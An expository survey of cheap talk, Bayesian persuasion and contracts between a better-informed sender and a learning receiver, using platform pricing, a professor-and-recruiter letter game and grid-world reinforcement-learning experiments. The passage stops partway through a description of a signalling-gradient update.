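# Contracts and signalling between learning agents whose rewards partly align

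## Who steers whom, and with what tools?

In many decisions one party has the knowledge and another makes the choice, as when a marketplace knows what shoppers want and a seller sets the price. Economists call the knowledgeable party the sender and the party that acts the receiver, and they study how far the sender can steer the receiver when the two want partly different things. Contract theorists, who study payments tied to actions, call the same pair principal and agent. More recently, computer scientists have asked the same question about software agents that learn by trial and error. In every version the sender can change what the receiver earns from an action, for instance by paying, or change what the receiver believes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses that division to separate incentives from persuasion.

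Online marketplaces are an everyday example, because the platform sees what all its shoppers look at and buy, while a seller sees little beyond its own sales. *On the Disclosure of Promotion Value in Platforms with Learning Sellers* (Gur, Macnamara and Saban, 2019) presents a model based on Amazon's product pages, where one seller's offer sits behind the prominent purchase buttons and rival offers appear further down. In the model, impatient shoppers consider only the featured offer and patient shoppers compare them all, so the share of impatient shoppers determines how much the featured spot is worth. Only the platform knows that share. A seller has much more reason to cut its price to win the spot if it believes the share is high. The platform wants shoppers to get the best value, while the seller wants revenue. Although the platform doesn't set the seller's price, it can influence it by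 choosing what to reveal. The seller also learns about the share from each sale or missed sale.

Real platforms differ in how much market data they share with sellers. UNSW BusinessThink's *Should online platforms share market data with sellers?* reports that Airbnb gives hosts an estimate of demand in their region, Upwork (a marketplace for freelancers) shows which tasks are popular, and Amazon shares nothing. According to Rental Scale-Up's *Airbnb Is Building Its Own AI Pricing Model*, Airbnb is now going further with a model that turns hotel rates, local events and booking lead times into a recommended nightly price, which a host can accept with a single tap. The recommended price is still a message, which the host can ignore.

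### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind most of the agents in this literature, describes such decisions in a few standard terms. The state is everything about the world at a given moment that bears on the outcome: how many people want the product, how impatient they are, what rivals charge. The action is what the agent picks, here a price. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or, for an agent that cannot see the whole state, given whatever it does see. The reward is a number that arrives after the action, such as the day's revenue. Over a long run of decisions the agent tries to maximise its return, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define in the usual way:

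G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent learns from reward when it shifts its policy towards actions that have brought high rewards so far, which it can do without being given a theory of demand.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) add the sender to this setting in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the sender sees the full state and the receiver sees only part of it. The sender picks a message, the receiver picks an action based on the message and its own partial view, and both receive rewards that depend on the state and the action. Neither reward depends directly on the message, so a message that the receiver ignores has no effect. A learning receiver also doesn't have to believe the messages. If "demand is high" has often coincided with unsold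 stock, a seller that tracks its own rewards will stop raising its price in response to that message.

### The outside option and the surplus

The better a receiver does alone, the harder it is to steer, because it can refuse the sender's offer and act on its own information. What it earns by doing so is its outside option. This can be a fixed number in a simple economic model, but for a learning agent it depends on skill and how far the agent can see. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) measured it in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*. Their receiver walks around a 10-by-10 grid looking for apples, while a sender that cannot move sees the whole grid. Acting alone, a receiver that could see one cell in each direction scored −20.81 per episode on average. (Scores in this game run about 21 points below the number of apples collected,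 so that receiver found almost no apples.) A receiver that could see five cells in each direction scored 11.69. When Sreenivas and Larson gave the receiver a more systematic way of searching, the two scores rose to −11.09 and 22.33.

The surplus is the total reward an arrangement creates beyond what the two agents would get without it. Suppose a seller who sets prices without demand data earns 100 a week, none of which goes to the platform, and the platform earns another 10 from advertising on the seller's page. With good demand data, the seller would earn 130 and the platform 13, so the surplus is 33. The size of the surplus does not determine how the two divide it. The platform could give the data away, or it could charge 29 for it, leaving the seller with 101 and the platform with 42. The seller should accept that charge, since it would still earn more than the 100 it gets without the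 data, but it should refuse a charge of 31, which would leave it with 99.

### Measuring partial alignment

A sender can disclose everything to a receiver that wants exactly the same thing, but the interests of platforms and sellers rarely align completely. How closely they align depends partly on how the platform earns its money. Liu and Wang (2025), in *How Different Types of Platforms Should Strategically Share Information With Manufacturers*, find that a platform that earns commissions shares its demand information with manufacturers, whereas one that buys and resells goods has no incentive to. Even a commission does not remove the conflict. *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies* (2021), a study of Airbnb, points out that a platform has reason to help its sellers set prices but may still pull those prices towards its own goals.

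Sreenivas and Larson measure the conflict between the two agents' interests as an angle, θ. Their grid also contains diamonds, so each agent has two reward values, one per apple and one per diamond. These two numbers define an arrow on a plane, and θ is the angle between the agents' arrows. The receiver is rewarded only for apples, so its arrow is always (1, 0). The sender's arrow is (cos θ, sin θ).

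| Angle | Sender's reward per apple | Sender's reward per diamond | What the sender wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | Apples, exactly like the receiver |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | Both, but diamonds more |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | Diamonds only |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | No apples collected |

At 90 degrees, apples do not affect the sender's reward, but the agents' interests still conflict because a step towards a diamond is often a step away from an apple. At 180 degrees, the sender loses a point for every apple the receiver picks up.

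The same idea works for tasks with any number of states and actions. Karwowski and colleagues represent a reward function as an arrow with one number for every pair of state and action, then remove the parts that no policy could affect. The angle between two of the resulting arrows is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) instead uses a correlation, from 1 to −1, which is the cosine of an angle once each agent's average reward is subtracted. Its definition makes explicit that the result depends on which states count and how heavily, which the angle can hide. Two agents who agree in common situations and clash in rare ones will look well aligned if the common situations carry most of the weight, and badly aligned if the rare ones do.

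### What each tool requires

The least demanding tool is cheap talk, which requires only a channel. Its messages bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard model, in which a better-informed sender sends a possibly noisy message and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. The weakness of cheap talk is that the receiver knows the sender, having seen the state, will say whatever serves its own interests.

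Committed signalling removes that freedom. Before seeing the state, the sender announces a signalling policy, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state, and it cannot change the rule afterwards. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. The rule can favour the sender, as in "We recommend every good student and one bad student in ten", but something must hold the sender to it once the sender knows the state and would like to make an exception. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's real-world examples, American prosecutors must by law disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register the design of a drug trial before they enrol anyone. For software, Dughmi, in *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, suggests publishing the source code of the signalling policy and letting receivers check it over time with audits or statistical tests. Statistical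 tests only work for a sender that sends many messages, because a single recommendation is consistent with almost any rule.

Commitment can also be partial. Frechette (2017) presented an experiment in which the sender first chooses a rule, then learns the state and may secretly revise the rule. The message comes from the original rule with a fixed probability, which sets the degree of commitment, from none at zero to full at one.

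A contract is a binding rule that moves reward between the agents depending on actions or outcomes. It needs somebody to enforce the payment and something verifiable to base it on. A posted price is easy to verify, but a seller's profit is harder because somebody has to see the costs. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out contracts by assuming that the sender can't make transfers and that no agreement can depend on the receiver's action. Sreenivas and Larson allow contracts and assume they are enforced, which they describe as normal practice in the literature. That is a fair way to isolate how contracts affect learning agents, but it leaves open who would enforce them. A marketplace that collects the seller's revenue before passing it on can easily deduct a share, but two programs that meet once with no intermediary have no such way to enforce payment.

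In economics, "signalling" often refers to costly signals, such as a degree that able students find easier to earn. In recent work on algorithms and learning, it usually means that the sender commits to a rule for choosing messages before it sees the state. Dughmi uses "signaling" and "persuasion" as alternative names for one field that assumes this commitment throughout. But Lin and colleagues call their model a "Markov signaling game", and Sreenivas and Larson class it as one where the sender lacks commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow use "signal" for the whole rule rather than for a single message. The safest way to tell whether a model assumes commitment is to check whether the sender can depart from its rule after seeing the state.

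### Who pays whom

In this literature, senders pay receivers and receivers pay senders, for different purposes. In a compliance payment, the sender pays the receiver for an action or outcome that the sender wants. In *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality*, Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues (2019) study a sender that commits to a rule for recommending actions and to a payment for each one. The receiver collects the payment only if it follows the recommendation. Their mathematics also allows negative payments, where the sender charges the receiver for following its advice, though they consider this less natural.

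A price for advice goes from the receiver to the sender, in return for information. Bergemann and Bonatti, in *Markets for Information*, distinguish buyers who pay in advance for a whole source of information from buyers who pay for particular pieces of it. An ordinary information seller wants only the revenue. The sender in Sreenivas and Larson's model also cares what the receiver does with the advice, and it charges a share c of the receiver's reward:

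sender's total = sender's own reward + c × receiver's reward

receiver's total = (1 − c) × receiver's reward

A seller who earns 130 with good data and 100 without it would pay up to 3/13 of the 130, or about 23 per cent, for the data. Such a contract is linear because the payment is a fixed fraction of a reward. In other linear contracts, the sender pays the receiver a share, conventionally written α.

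A share c transfers money to the sender and gives it a stake in the receiver's success, which turns the sender's arrow towards the receiver's. If a sender at 90 degrees, with rewards (0, 1), collects half of the receiver's reward, its effective rewards become (0.5, 1), an angle of about 63 degrees. A compliance payment instead makes the receiver want more of what the sender wants.

### The professor and the recruiter

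We can compare all of these tools in one small game. Dughmi adapted it from Kamenica and Gentzkow's story of a prosecutor and a judge, and Sreenivas and Larson later used it to test learning agents. A professor (the sender) writes a letter about a student to a recruiter (the receiver), who decides whether to hire the student. One student in three is strong, and the rest are weak. The professor knows whether this student is strong, but the recruiter knows only the odds. The professor gains a point if the student is hired. The recruiter gains a point for hiring a strong student and loses L points for hiring a weak one, with L = 1 in the standard version.

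| | Strong student (1 in 3) | Weak student (2 in 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter hires | Recruiter +1, professor +1 | Recruiter −L, professor +1 |
| Recruiter does not hire | Both 0 | Both 0 |

A recruiter with no information who hires anyway can expect

(1/3) × 1 + (2/3) × (−L) = (1 − 2L)/3

which is negative whenever L is above 1/2. In the standard version it comes to −1/3 per student. The uninformed recruiter therefore hires nobody, and a learning recruiter that began by hiring at random would find this out from its own losses. Its outside option is zero, and the professor gets zero as well. If L were below 1/2 the recruiter would hire everyone, and the professor would have nothing left to ask for.

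The recruiter and the professor agree completely about strong students and disagree completely about weak ones. With L = 1, their rewards from hiring a strong and a weak student are (1, −1) for the recruiter and (1, 1) for the professor. The angle between these vectors is 90 degrees if both kinds of student count equally, and about 109 degrees if students are weighted by how common they are. The two can still gain from cooperating. Hiring a strong student creates two points in total, while hiring a weak one at L = 1 only shifts a point from the recruiter to the professor, so the largest possible surplus is 2/3 of a point per student.

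## How much can a sender achieve with cheap talk?

In the letter game, the professor gains nothing from cheap talk. Suppose the recruiter hires more often after reading "excellent" than after reading anything else. The professor gains a point from any hire, so will write "excellent" about every student, strong or weak. The word then carries no information, and the recruiter, who still sees only a one-in-three chance that a student is strong, stops hiring.

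Cleverer letters don't help, because the professor will only send letters that offer the best available chance of a hire, so every letter in use must offer the same chance. If that chance were above zero, the recruiter would have to believe, after each of these letters, that the student was at least 50 per cent likely to be strong (with L = 1). But the recruiter's beliefs must average out to the original one in three across all the letters, which is impossible if each is at least 50 per cent. So the recruiter hires nobody and both sides earn zero, as they would without letters. This example has no payments, although a promised payment can sometimes make cheap talk credible.

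Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. The messages carry no useful information, the receiver ignores them, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Every cheap-talk game has one, because the sender gains nothing by being informative if the receiver isn't listening, and the receiver gains nothing by listening if the sender isn't informative. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that some games have no other kind of equilibrium. These include games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, and games like the professor's, where there are two actions and the sender always prefers the same one.

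Giving the receiver a third option can change that. Wolitzky takes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will buy at most one. Each good is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the buyer, and so is the buyer's alternative of keeping the money. Without advice, the buyer expects either good to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. The seller earns the same from either sale and has no reason to lie about which good is better, so the buyer can believe the comparison. This raises both the expected value of the recommended good and the chance of a sale to 2/3. However, if the seller had even a small private preference for selling one of the goods, that preference could determine the message instead.

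### When interests partly align

Crawford and Sobel worked out what happens between full agreement and full conflict. In the version of their model that most later work uses, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver's action is also a number, a, and the payoffs are:

receiver's payoff = −(a − θ)²

sender's payoff = −(a − θ − b)²

The receiver wants a to equal θ, while the sender wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. For example, θ could be the price that would earn a host the most, and b the extra amount the platform would like the host to charge.

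Full honesty is not an equilibrium at any positive bias b. With b = 0.1, if the receiver took every report at face value, a sender that saw 0.5 would report 0.6. If the receiver then subtracted 0.1 from every report, the sender would add 0.2. In every equilibrium of this model, the sender in effect divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reveals only which interval θ is in.

The lengths of the intervals follow from a short calculation. Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1, where N is the number of intervals. A receiver that knows only that θ lies between two boundaries picks the midpoint. A sender whose state is exactly on the boundary tₙ must be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the message for the interval above, since otherwise a sender just to one side would switch. Its ideal action, tₙ + b, must therefore be halfway between the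 two midpoints:

tₙ + b = ½ × [(tₙ₋₁ + tₙ)/2 + (tₙ + tₙ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging this gives:

tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) + 4b

So each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, the N intervals together have length Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which has to equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the same limit with the bias on the receiver's side, which reverses the order of the intervals, so the longest comes first. Dean also notes that the wording of the messages doesn't matter, so the sender could use the names of football teams.

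With b = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the agents can use at most two. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The sender therefore reveals only whether θ is below or above 0.3, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the sender's preferred action is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses.

The table shows the most informative equilibrium at several biases. Its last column compares the receiver's average loss with the loss of 1/12 under babbling.

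| Bias b | Intervals | Boundaries | Share of the receiver's loss that talk removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

The vagueness hurts the sender too. Its average loss is always the receiver's plus b², so at b = 0.1 it loses about 0.041, compared with only 0.01 under full honesty. If the sender could bind itself to a disclosure rule before seeing the state, it would choose to be honest, but once it has seen the state, it would rather exaggerate.

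The condition on N sets only an upper limit. There is an equilibrium for every number of intervals up to the maximum, so babbling is still an equilibrium at b = 0.1. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof of this theorem and gives a correct one.) Economists usually focus on the equilibrium with the most intervals, which is also the best for both sides before the sender sees the state. Wolitzky describes one argument for it, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel. A sender with an upward bias should be believable when it admits to the lowest possible state, so in a reasonable equilibrium it shouldn't gain by admitting it. At b = 0.1, a sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.1. Under babbling it gets 0.5, so it would rather admit the state and get 0. With two intervals it gets 0.15, which is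 closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so it wouldn't gain by admitting the state.

These limits apply to a single message over a reliable channel, and agents can sometimes do better with a longer conversation or an unreliable channel. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, show that a longer conversation helps for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, including some at which one message achieves nothing. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, prove that a small chance of garbling the message can raise welfare at almost every bias. They trace the idea to Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Its absence therefore reveals less, and the sender becomes willing to send the pigeon when there is something to report.

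### Two agents that learn together

So far both agents have known the game and each other's strategies. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested whether two simple learners would end up in the same place. They used six states (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), six messages and eleven actions. The sender keeps a table with its estimated reward for each message in each state, and the receiver keeps one with its estimated reward for each action after each message. After every round, each agent updates only the entry it has just used:

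new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

An agent usually picks the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others, though it experiments less over time and eventually stops. Both agents are memoryless. Their choices can't depend on earlier rounds, so the receiver can't punish a lie and the sender can't build a reputation. Condorelli and Furlan chose this design to represent a large population of agents who meet anonymously.

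They ran the game 1,000 times at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5. Every run settled down, usually in under a million rounds, and most settled on an equilibrium. Where the agents missed, they lost very little by it, about 0.00085 on average at worst. The messages became steadily less informative as the bias grew. Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. Above 0.3 they had nothing to find, because babbling is the only equilibrium there. (The cut-off is 0.3 rather than 0.25 because this game has only six states.)

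The learners did less well at low biases. With states 0.2 apart, the sender can't exaggerate by just a little, so full disclosure remains an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1. Yet the learners disclosed everything only when the bias was almost zero. By about 0.05 they had moved to the less informative equilibrium that becomes the best available only above 0.1. Longer exploration brought them closer to the best equilibrium. By contrast, Condorelli and Furlan note that human senders and receivers in laboratory versions of the game tend to communicate more than the most informative equilibrium predicts.

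In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, while the sender earned more than under babbling. A receiver that responds perfectly can't do worse than ignoring the sender, so this one was making a mistake that benefited the sender. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions to choose from.

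### A learning sender and a receiver that keeps up

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) let only the sender learn. The sender uses Q-learning, a standard method that here updates a table of estimated rewards in nearly the same way as Condorelli and Furlan's agents do. The receiver knows the sender's current policy, including how often the sender experiments, and always picks the best action given that policy. The receiver doesn't try to train the sender with rewards or punishments. Calvano and colleagues have in mind a platform like Airbnb that sends price suggestions to many hosts, none of whom can influence the algorithm alone.

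When the two agents want the same thing, babbling is unstable. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in state 0.8 than elsewhere, the receiver responds to it with a slightly higher action. That action earns more reward in state 0.8, so the sender uses the message there even more. It earns less in state 0.1, so the sender stops using the message there. Through this feedback, small chance differences in how the sender uses messages grow into a language.

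Calvano and colleagues prove that this process guarantees a minimum amount of information, and that the guarantee approaches full disclosure as the number of states grows. They tested this with 21 states and 1,000 runs, starting both from babbling and from full disclosure. On a scale where 0 is what the agents earn with no information and 1 is what they earn with full disclosure, scores ranged from 0.98, exactly the guaranteed minimum, to 0.997. No run ended at full disclosure, not even those that started there. The sender typically revealed states near the middle precisely and lumped together states near the two ends.

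The reason is the sender's own exploration. Suppose the sender reports honestly 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a message at random. After the message for 0.9, the receiver's best action is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

because a random message says nothing about the state and the average state is 0.5. This cautious response is right for the receiver, but both agents would prefer 0.9 whenever the state really is 0.9. The sender can get closer by exaggerating, since the message for 0.95 produces an action of 0.905. But once it uses that message for 0.9 as well, the two states share a message and the receiver can no longer tell them apart.

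By the end of each run, the sender in the experiment picked a message at random only about once in a thousand rounds, too rarely to make exaggeration worthwhile. It had adopted the lumped messages early, when it was exploring heavily, and then got stuck with them. When Calvano and colleagues reduced exploration very slowly, the sender nearly always abandoned the lumped messages and reached full disclosure.

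### Why a biased sender never settles

Calvano and colleagues prove that the learning sender never settles on an equilibrium if its bias is above half the gap between neighbouring states, or 0.025 with 21 states. This happens because the sender has spare messages: an equilibrium with two intervals needs only two of its 21. It sends the other 19 only by accident, so a receiver that gets one learns nothing about the state and plays 0.5. With a bias of 0.1, a sender in state 0.4 does best when the receiver plays 0.5, but in the two-interval equilibrium the receiver plays 0.65. The sender therefore learns to use a spare message, and the equilibrium breaks down. It could instead treat the spare messages as synonyms, but that isn't stable either, because any small difference in how it uses them tends to grow.

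The sender's use of messages then cycles. In lower states, the sender keeps using the messages of slightly higher states to push the action up. In those higher states, it switches to other messages so that the receiver doesn't confuse them with the lower ones. Eventually it stops using the message that once meant the lowest state. The receiver then treats that message as random and answers with 0.5, which makes the message attractive to the sender when the state is near the middle. The sender also groups the highest states together, and those groups don't change.

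At both biases tested, 0.1 and 0.2, both agents earned more reward with this constantly changing language than in the best equilibrium of the original game. In an equilibrium, the sender must not be able to gain by switching messages, and only coarse messages meet that condition. The cycling sender is always drifting towards a better message in some state, but the receiver reinterprets the messages as fast as they change, so exaggeration never benefits the sender for long and the messages can remain precise.

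Calvano and colleagues conclude that a platform could do better by letting a learning algorithm choose its recommendations than by calculating the best equilibrium itself. This depends on receivers keeping up as the meanings of messages change. The theoretical results still hold if the receiver has to learn, provided it learns faster than the sender. If it learns more slowly, Calvano and colleagues expect less informative messages and perhaps a collapse into babbling, but they haven't tested this. Their simulations show similar patterns when some receivers instead take messages at face value, as a host might with a suggested price. Platforms also face a trade-off, because slowly reducing exploration leads to full disclosure when interests align but lowers the sender's payoff when they don't.

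Condorelli and Furlan's agents settled down at the same biases, most likely because both eventually stop exploring. After that, a message the sender has abandoned never arrives again, so the receiver's response to it stays at whatever it last learned. By then, that response gives the sender no reason to use the message again. Calvano and colleagues' sender never stops experimenting entirely, so abandoned messages keep arriving, and the receiver, which treats them as random, keeps answering 0.5. The receivers also differ in speed. Condorelli and Furlan's learns from its own rewards at the same rate as the sender, while Calvano and colleagues' adjusts at once. Neither study changes these features one at a time, so it isn't certain how much each contributes.

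### Agents built from neural networks

Deep learning researchers have mostly studied agents with a shared goal. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that when interests diverge, a selfish sender gives the receiver a reason to stop paying attention. Early attempts to train competing agents to talk mostly failed.

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, showed that agents can learn to communicate without complete agreement. They placed the sender's and the receiver's targets on a circle, between 0 and 180 degrees apart, and trained both agents with standard methods. (These degrees measure the distance between targets, not the angle between reward arrows that Sreenivas and Larson use.) Communication shrank as the targets moved apart and was negligible from about 120 degrees. The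 pattern from the 1982 model therefore also appears with much more complex learners. However, nobody has worked out the equilibria of the circular game, so we can't tell whether these agents did as well as they could have.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also separate communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation, which benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. A message that changes the receiver's behaviour could be either, so testing for communication requires measuring both agents' rewards. By that standard, the sender was manipulating Condorelli and Furlan's receiver when it left the receiver worse off than silence would have.

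A sender may also gain nothing from talking. Noukhovitch and colleagues re-ran a negotiation game in which earlier self-interested agents had failed to communicate, and found that the agent with the advantage learned to stay silent. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) describes similar behaviour in IC3Net, a system whose competing agents learned to communicate only when it benefited them, for example before they had reached their target. Noukhovitch and colleagues dispute how competitive that set-up was, so it is weaker evidence about agents whose interests conflict.

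## What does a sender gain by committing to a signalling policy?

Cheap talk gains the professor nothing in the letter game because the recruiter knows the professor would praise any student. The professor would do much better if the professor could make a binding promise in advance to praise only some of the weak students. Committed signalling involves no payments between sender and receiver.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a signalling policy that the receiver knows. After each message, the receiver works out how likely each state is and takes the action that is best for itself.

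Suppose the professor commits to recommending every strong student and a fraction q of the weak ones. With L = 1, a recruiter who hires everyone the professor recommends earns, per student,

(1/3) × 1 + (2/3) × q × (−1) = (1 − 2q)/3

This is at least zero when q is at most 1/2. The professor earns (1 + 2q)/3, which grows with q, so the professor chooses q = 1/2.

| Professor's rule | Chance that a recommended student is strong | Professor earns | Recruiter earns |
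|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend everyone | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend only strong students | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Recommend strong students and half the weak ones | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |

The professor can earn at most 2/3 under any rule. The recruiter hires only when a student is at least 50 per cent likely to be strong, and its estimates must average one in three across all students, so at most two thirds of them can reach that threshold. In cheap talk, the same averaging ruled out any hiring, because the professor would send only letters with the best chance of a hire. A committed professor also sends letters with a worse chance, to the other half of the weak students, and this makes the recommendations believable.

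Full disclosure already creates the whole surplus of 2/3, so the professor's extra 1/3 comes entirely from the recruiter's payoff. The recruiter earns the same as it would without any letters.

### The obedience constraint

The same reasoning works with any number of states and actions. If two messages lead the receiver to the same action, the sender can merge them, because an action that is best after each message is still best when the receiver can't tell which of the two it would have been. The sender therefore never needs more messages than there are actions, and each message can simply recommend one. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, use this simplification, and it leaves only the question of whether the receiver will do as the sender recommends. It will if, for every pair of actions a and a′,

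Σ μ(s) × φ(a | s) × [r(s, a) − r(s, a′)] ≥ 0, summing over all states s

Here μ(s) is the probability of state s before any message, φ(a | s) is the probability that the sender recommends a in that state, and r is the receiver's reward. This obedience constraint requires that, when the sender recommends a, the receiver does at least as well on average by choosing a as by choosing any alternative. For hiring in the letter game, it reduces to 1/3 − (2/3)q ≥ 0. The constraints and the sender's expected reward are linear in the probabilities φ, so linear programming, a standard method, can find the best policy quickly unless the number of states is enormous.

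The best policy can be hard to guess. Dughmi and Xu describe an adviser to an investor who is choosing between two stocks, each equally likely to be poor, steady or volatile. The investor wants short-term returns, which are 0 for a poor stock, slightly more than 1 for a steady one and 2 for a volatile one. The adviser wants long-term returns, which are 1 for a steady stock and 0 for the others. Full disclosure earns the adviser 1/3 on average, because the investor picks a volatile stock whenever there is one, and saying nothing also earns 1/3. The adviser earns 5/9 by committing to recommend the steady stock when exactly one is steady, and either stock at random otherwise. The investor does slightly better by following this advice than by ignoring it, because when exactly one stock is steady, the other returns only 1 on average. However, the investor gains almost nothing compared with having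 no adviser.

### When the receiver has to work out the rule

*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates commitment into three promises: the sender fixes its policy before play starts, tells the receiver truthfully what the policy is, and then sticks to it. A learning receiver may have to do without the second promise and infer the policy from the messages it gets and what happens afterwards.

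The professor's best rule works badly when the recruiter has to infer it from experience, because it leaves the recruiter indifferent between hiring and not hiring. Models usually assume that the receiver breaks such ties in the sender's favour. But after 20 recommendations under that rule, the recruiter has a 41 per cent chance of having seen more weak students than strong ones, and might then reasonably stop hiring. If the professor recommended only a quarter of the weak students, that chance would fall to about 4 per cent. The professor's expected payoff would be 1/2 rather than 2/3, and the recruiter's would be 1/6. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies the general problem and finds that senders do significantly better with policies designed to be inferred than with policies that would be optimal if the receiver knew the rule.

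A small error in the sender's beliefs can likewise reduce its payoff to zero. Suppose the professor believes that a third of students are strong, but the recruiter knows that the true figure is 30 per cent. If the professor recommended all the strong students and half the weak ones, hiring them would give the recruiter 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05 per student in the class. The recruiter would therefore ignore every letter, and the professor would earn nothing. Recommending only 40 per cent of the weak students would have earned the professor 0.58.

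### How honest must a sender be in a longer game?

In the grid game from Sreenivas and Larson, the receiver makes a long series of moves, and a full signalling policy would need a probability for every recommendation in every arrangement of the grid. Sreenivas and Larson reduce the policy to a single number, p. At each step, with probability p, the sender recommends the move that is best for the receiver. Otherwise it recommends the move that is best for itself. The sender announces p at the start of each episode and cannot change it until the next.

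Three quantities determine how low the sender can set p:

- V_RR is what the receiver earns in an episode by following the policy that is best for the receiver.
- V_RS is what the receiver earns by following the policy that is best for the sender.
- U0 is the receiver's outside option, what it earns by acting alone.

A receiver that always follows the advice expects p × V_RR + (1 − p) × V_RS. For this to be at least U0, p must be at least

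p_min = (U0 − V_RS) / (V_RR − V_RS)

The sender's reward falls as p rises, so it chooses p_min, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the letter game, V_RR is 1/3, V_RS is −1/3 (the recruiter's loss from hiring everyone) and U0 is zero, so p_min is 1/2. This gives the same rule as before. The professor recommends strong students under either policy, and recommends weak students only when serving its own interest, which is half the time.

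The formula also shows that better information of its own strengthens the receiver's bargaining position and forces the sender to be more helpful, because U0 depends on how well the receiver sees, while V_RR and V_RS don't. We can estimate this effect for a sender that wants only diamonds, at 90 degrees. Receivers in Sreenivas and Larson's experiments scored about 53.7 with a sender that shared their interests and about −6.3 with a diamond-seeking sender whose advice they mostly had to take. These scores are reasonable stand-ins for V_RR and V_RS, respectively.

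| Receiver | Outside option | Estimated p_min |
|---|---|---|
| Sees 1 cell, simple search | −20.81 | 0 |
| Sees 1 cell, systematic search | −11.09 | 0 |
| Sees 5 cells, simple search | 11.69 | 0.30 |
| Sees 5 cells, systematic search | 22.33 | 0.48 |

The short-sighted receivers should accept advice that leads only to diamonds, because they come across more apples on the way than they would find alone. In training, too, senders generally settled on a higher p when the receiver could see further, at least while the two agents' interests didn't diverge too far.

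The formula for these estimates averages two whole episodes, which would be exact if the sender chose one policy per episode. But the sender chooses again at each step, so a receiver that follows every recommendation can end up walking back and forth between an apple and a diamond, and may earn less than the average.

The formula also assumes that the receiver must follow all the advice or none. Sreenivas and Larson's "obedience constraint" is closer to a participation constraint, because it requires only that accepting the whole offer is at least as good as the outside option. But a receiver that can see an apple to its left can ignore a recommendation to go right and still follow the others. The two constraints are equivalent in the letter game because the recruiter makes only one decision and has no information of its own.

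### Teaching a sender to persuade a learner

Sreenivas and Larson specify the sender's commitment and its two policies in advance. Lin and colleagues instead train both agents from scratch in their Markov signalling game, where the sender can change its policy at any time. The sender's policy φ(σ | s, o) gives the probability of message σ when the state is s and the receiver's partial view is o. The receiver's policy π(a | o, σ) gives the probability of action a, which also affects the next state.

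A signalling policy is harder to learn than a payment policy. A payment changes the reward the receiver learns from, while a message is an input to the receiver's decision. Changing the signalling policy therefore changes which actions the receiver tries and which states it visits, which together determine all the data it learns from. Early in training the messages are close to random, so a sensible receiver learns to ignore them, and both agents can get stuck in this state, called babbling.

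Lin and colleagues' first remedy is a new update rule for the sender, the signalling gradient. It adjusts the sender's parameters in proportion to the average of

W(s, a) × [∇ log φ(σ | s, o) + ∇ log π(a | o, σ)]

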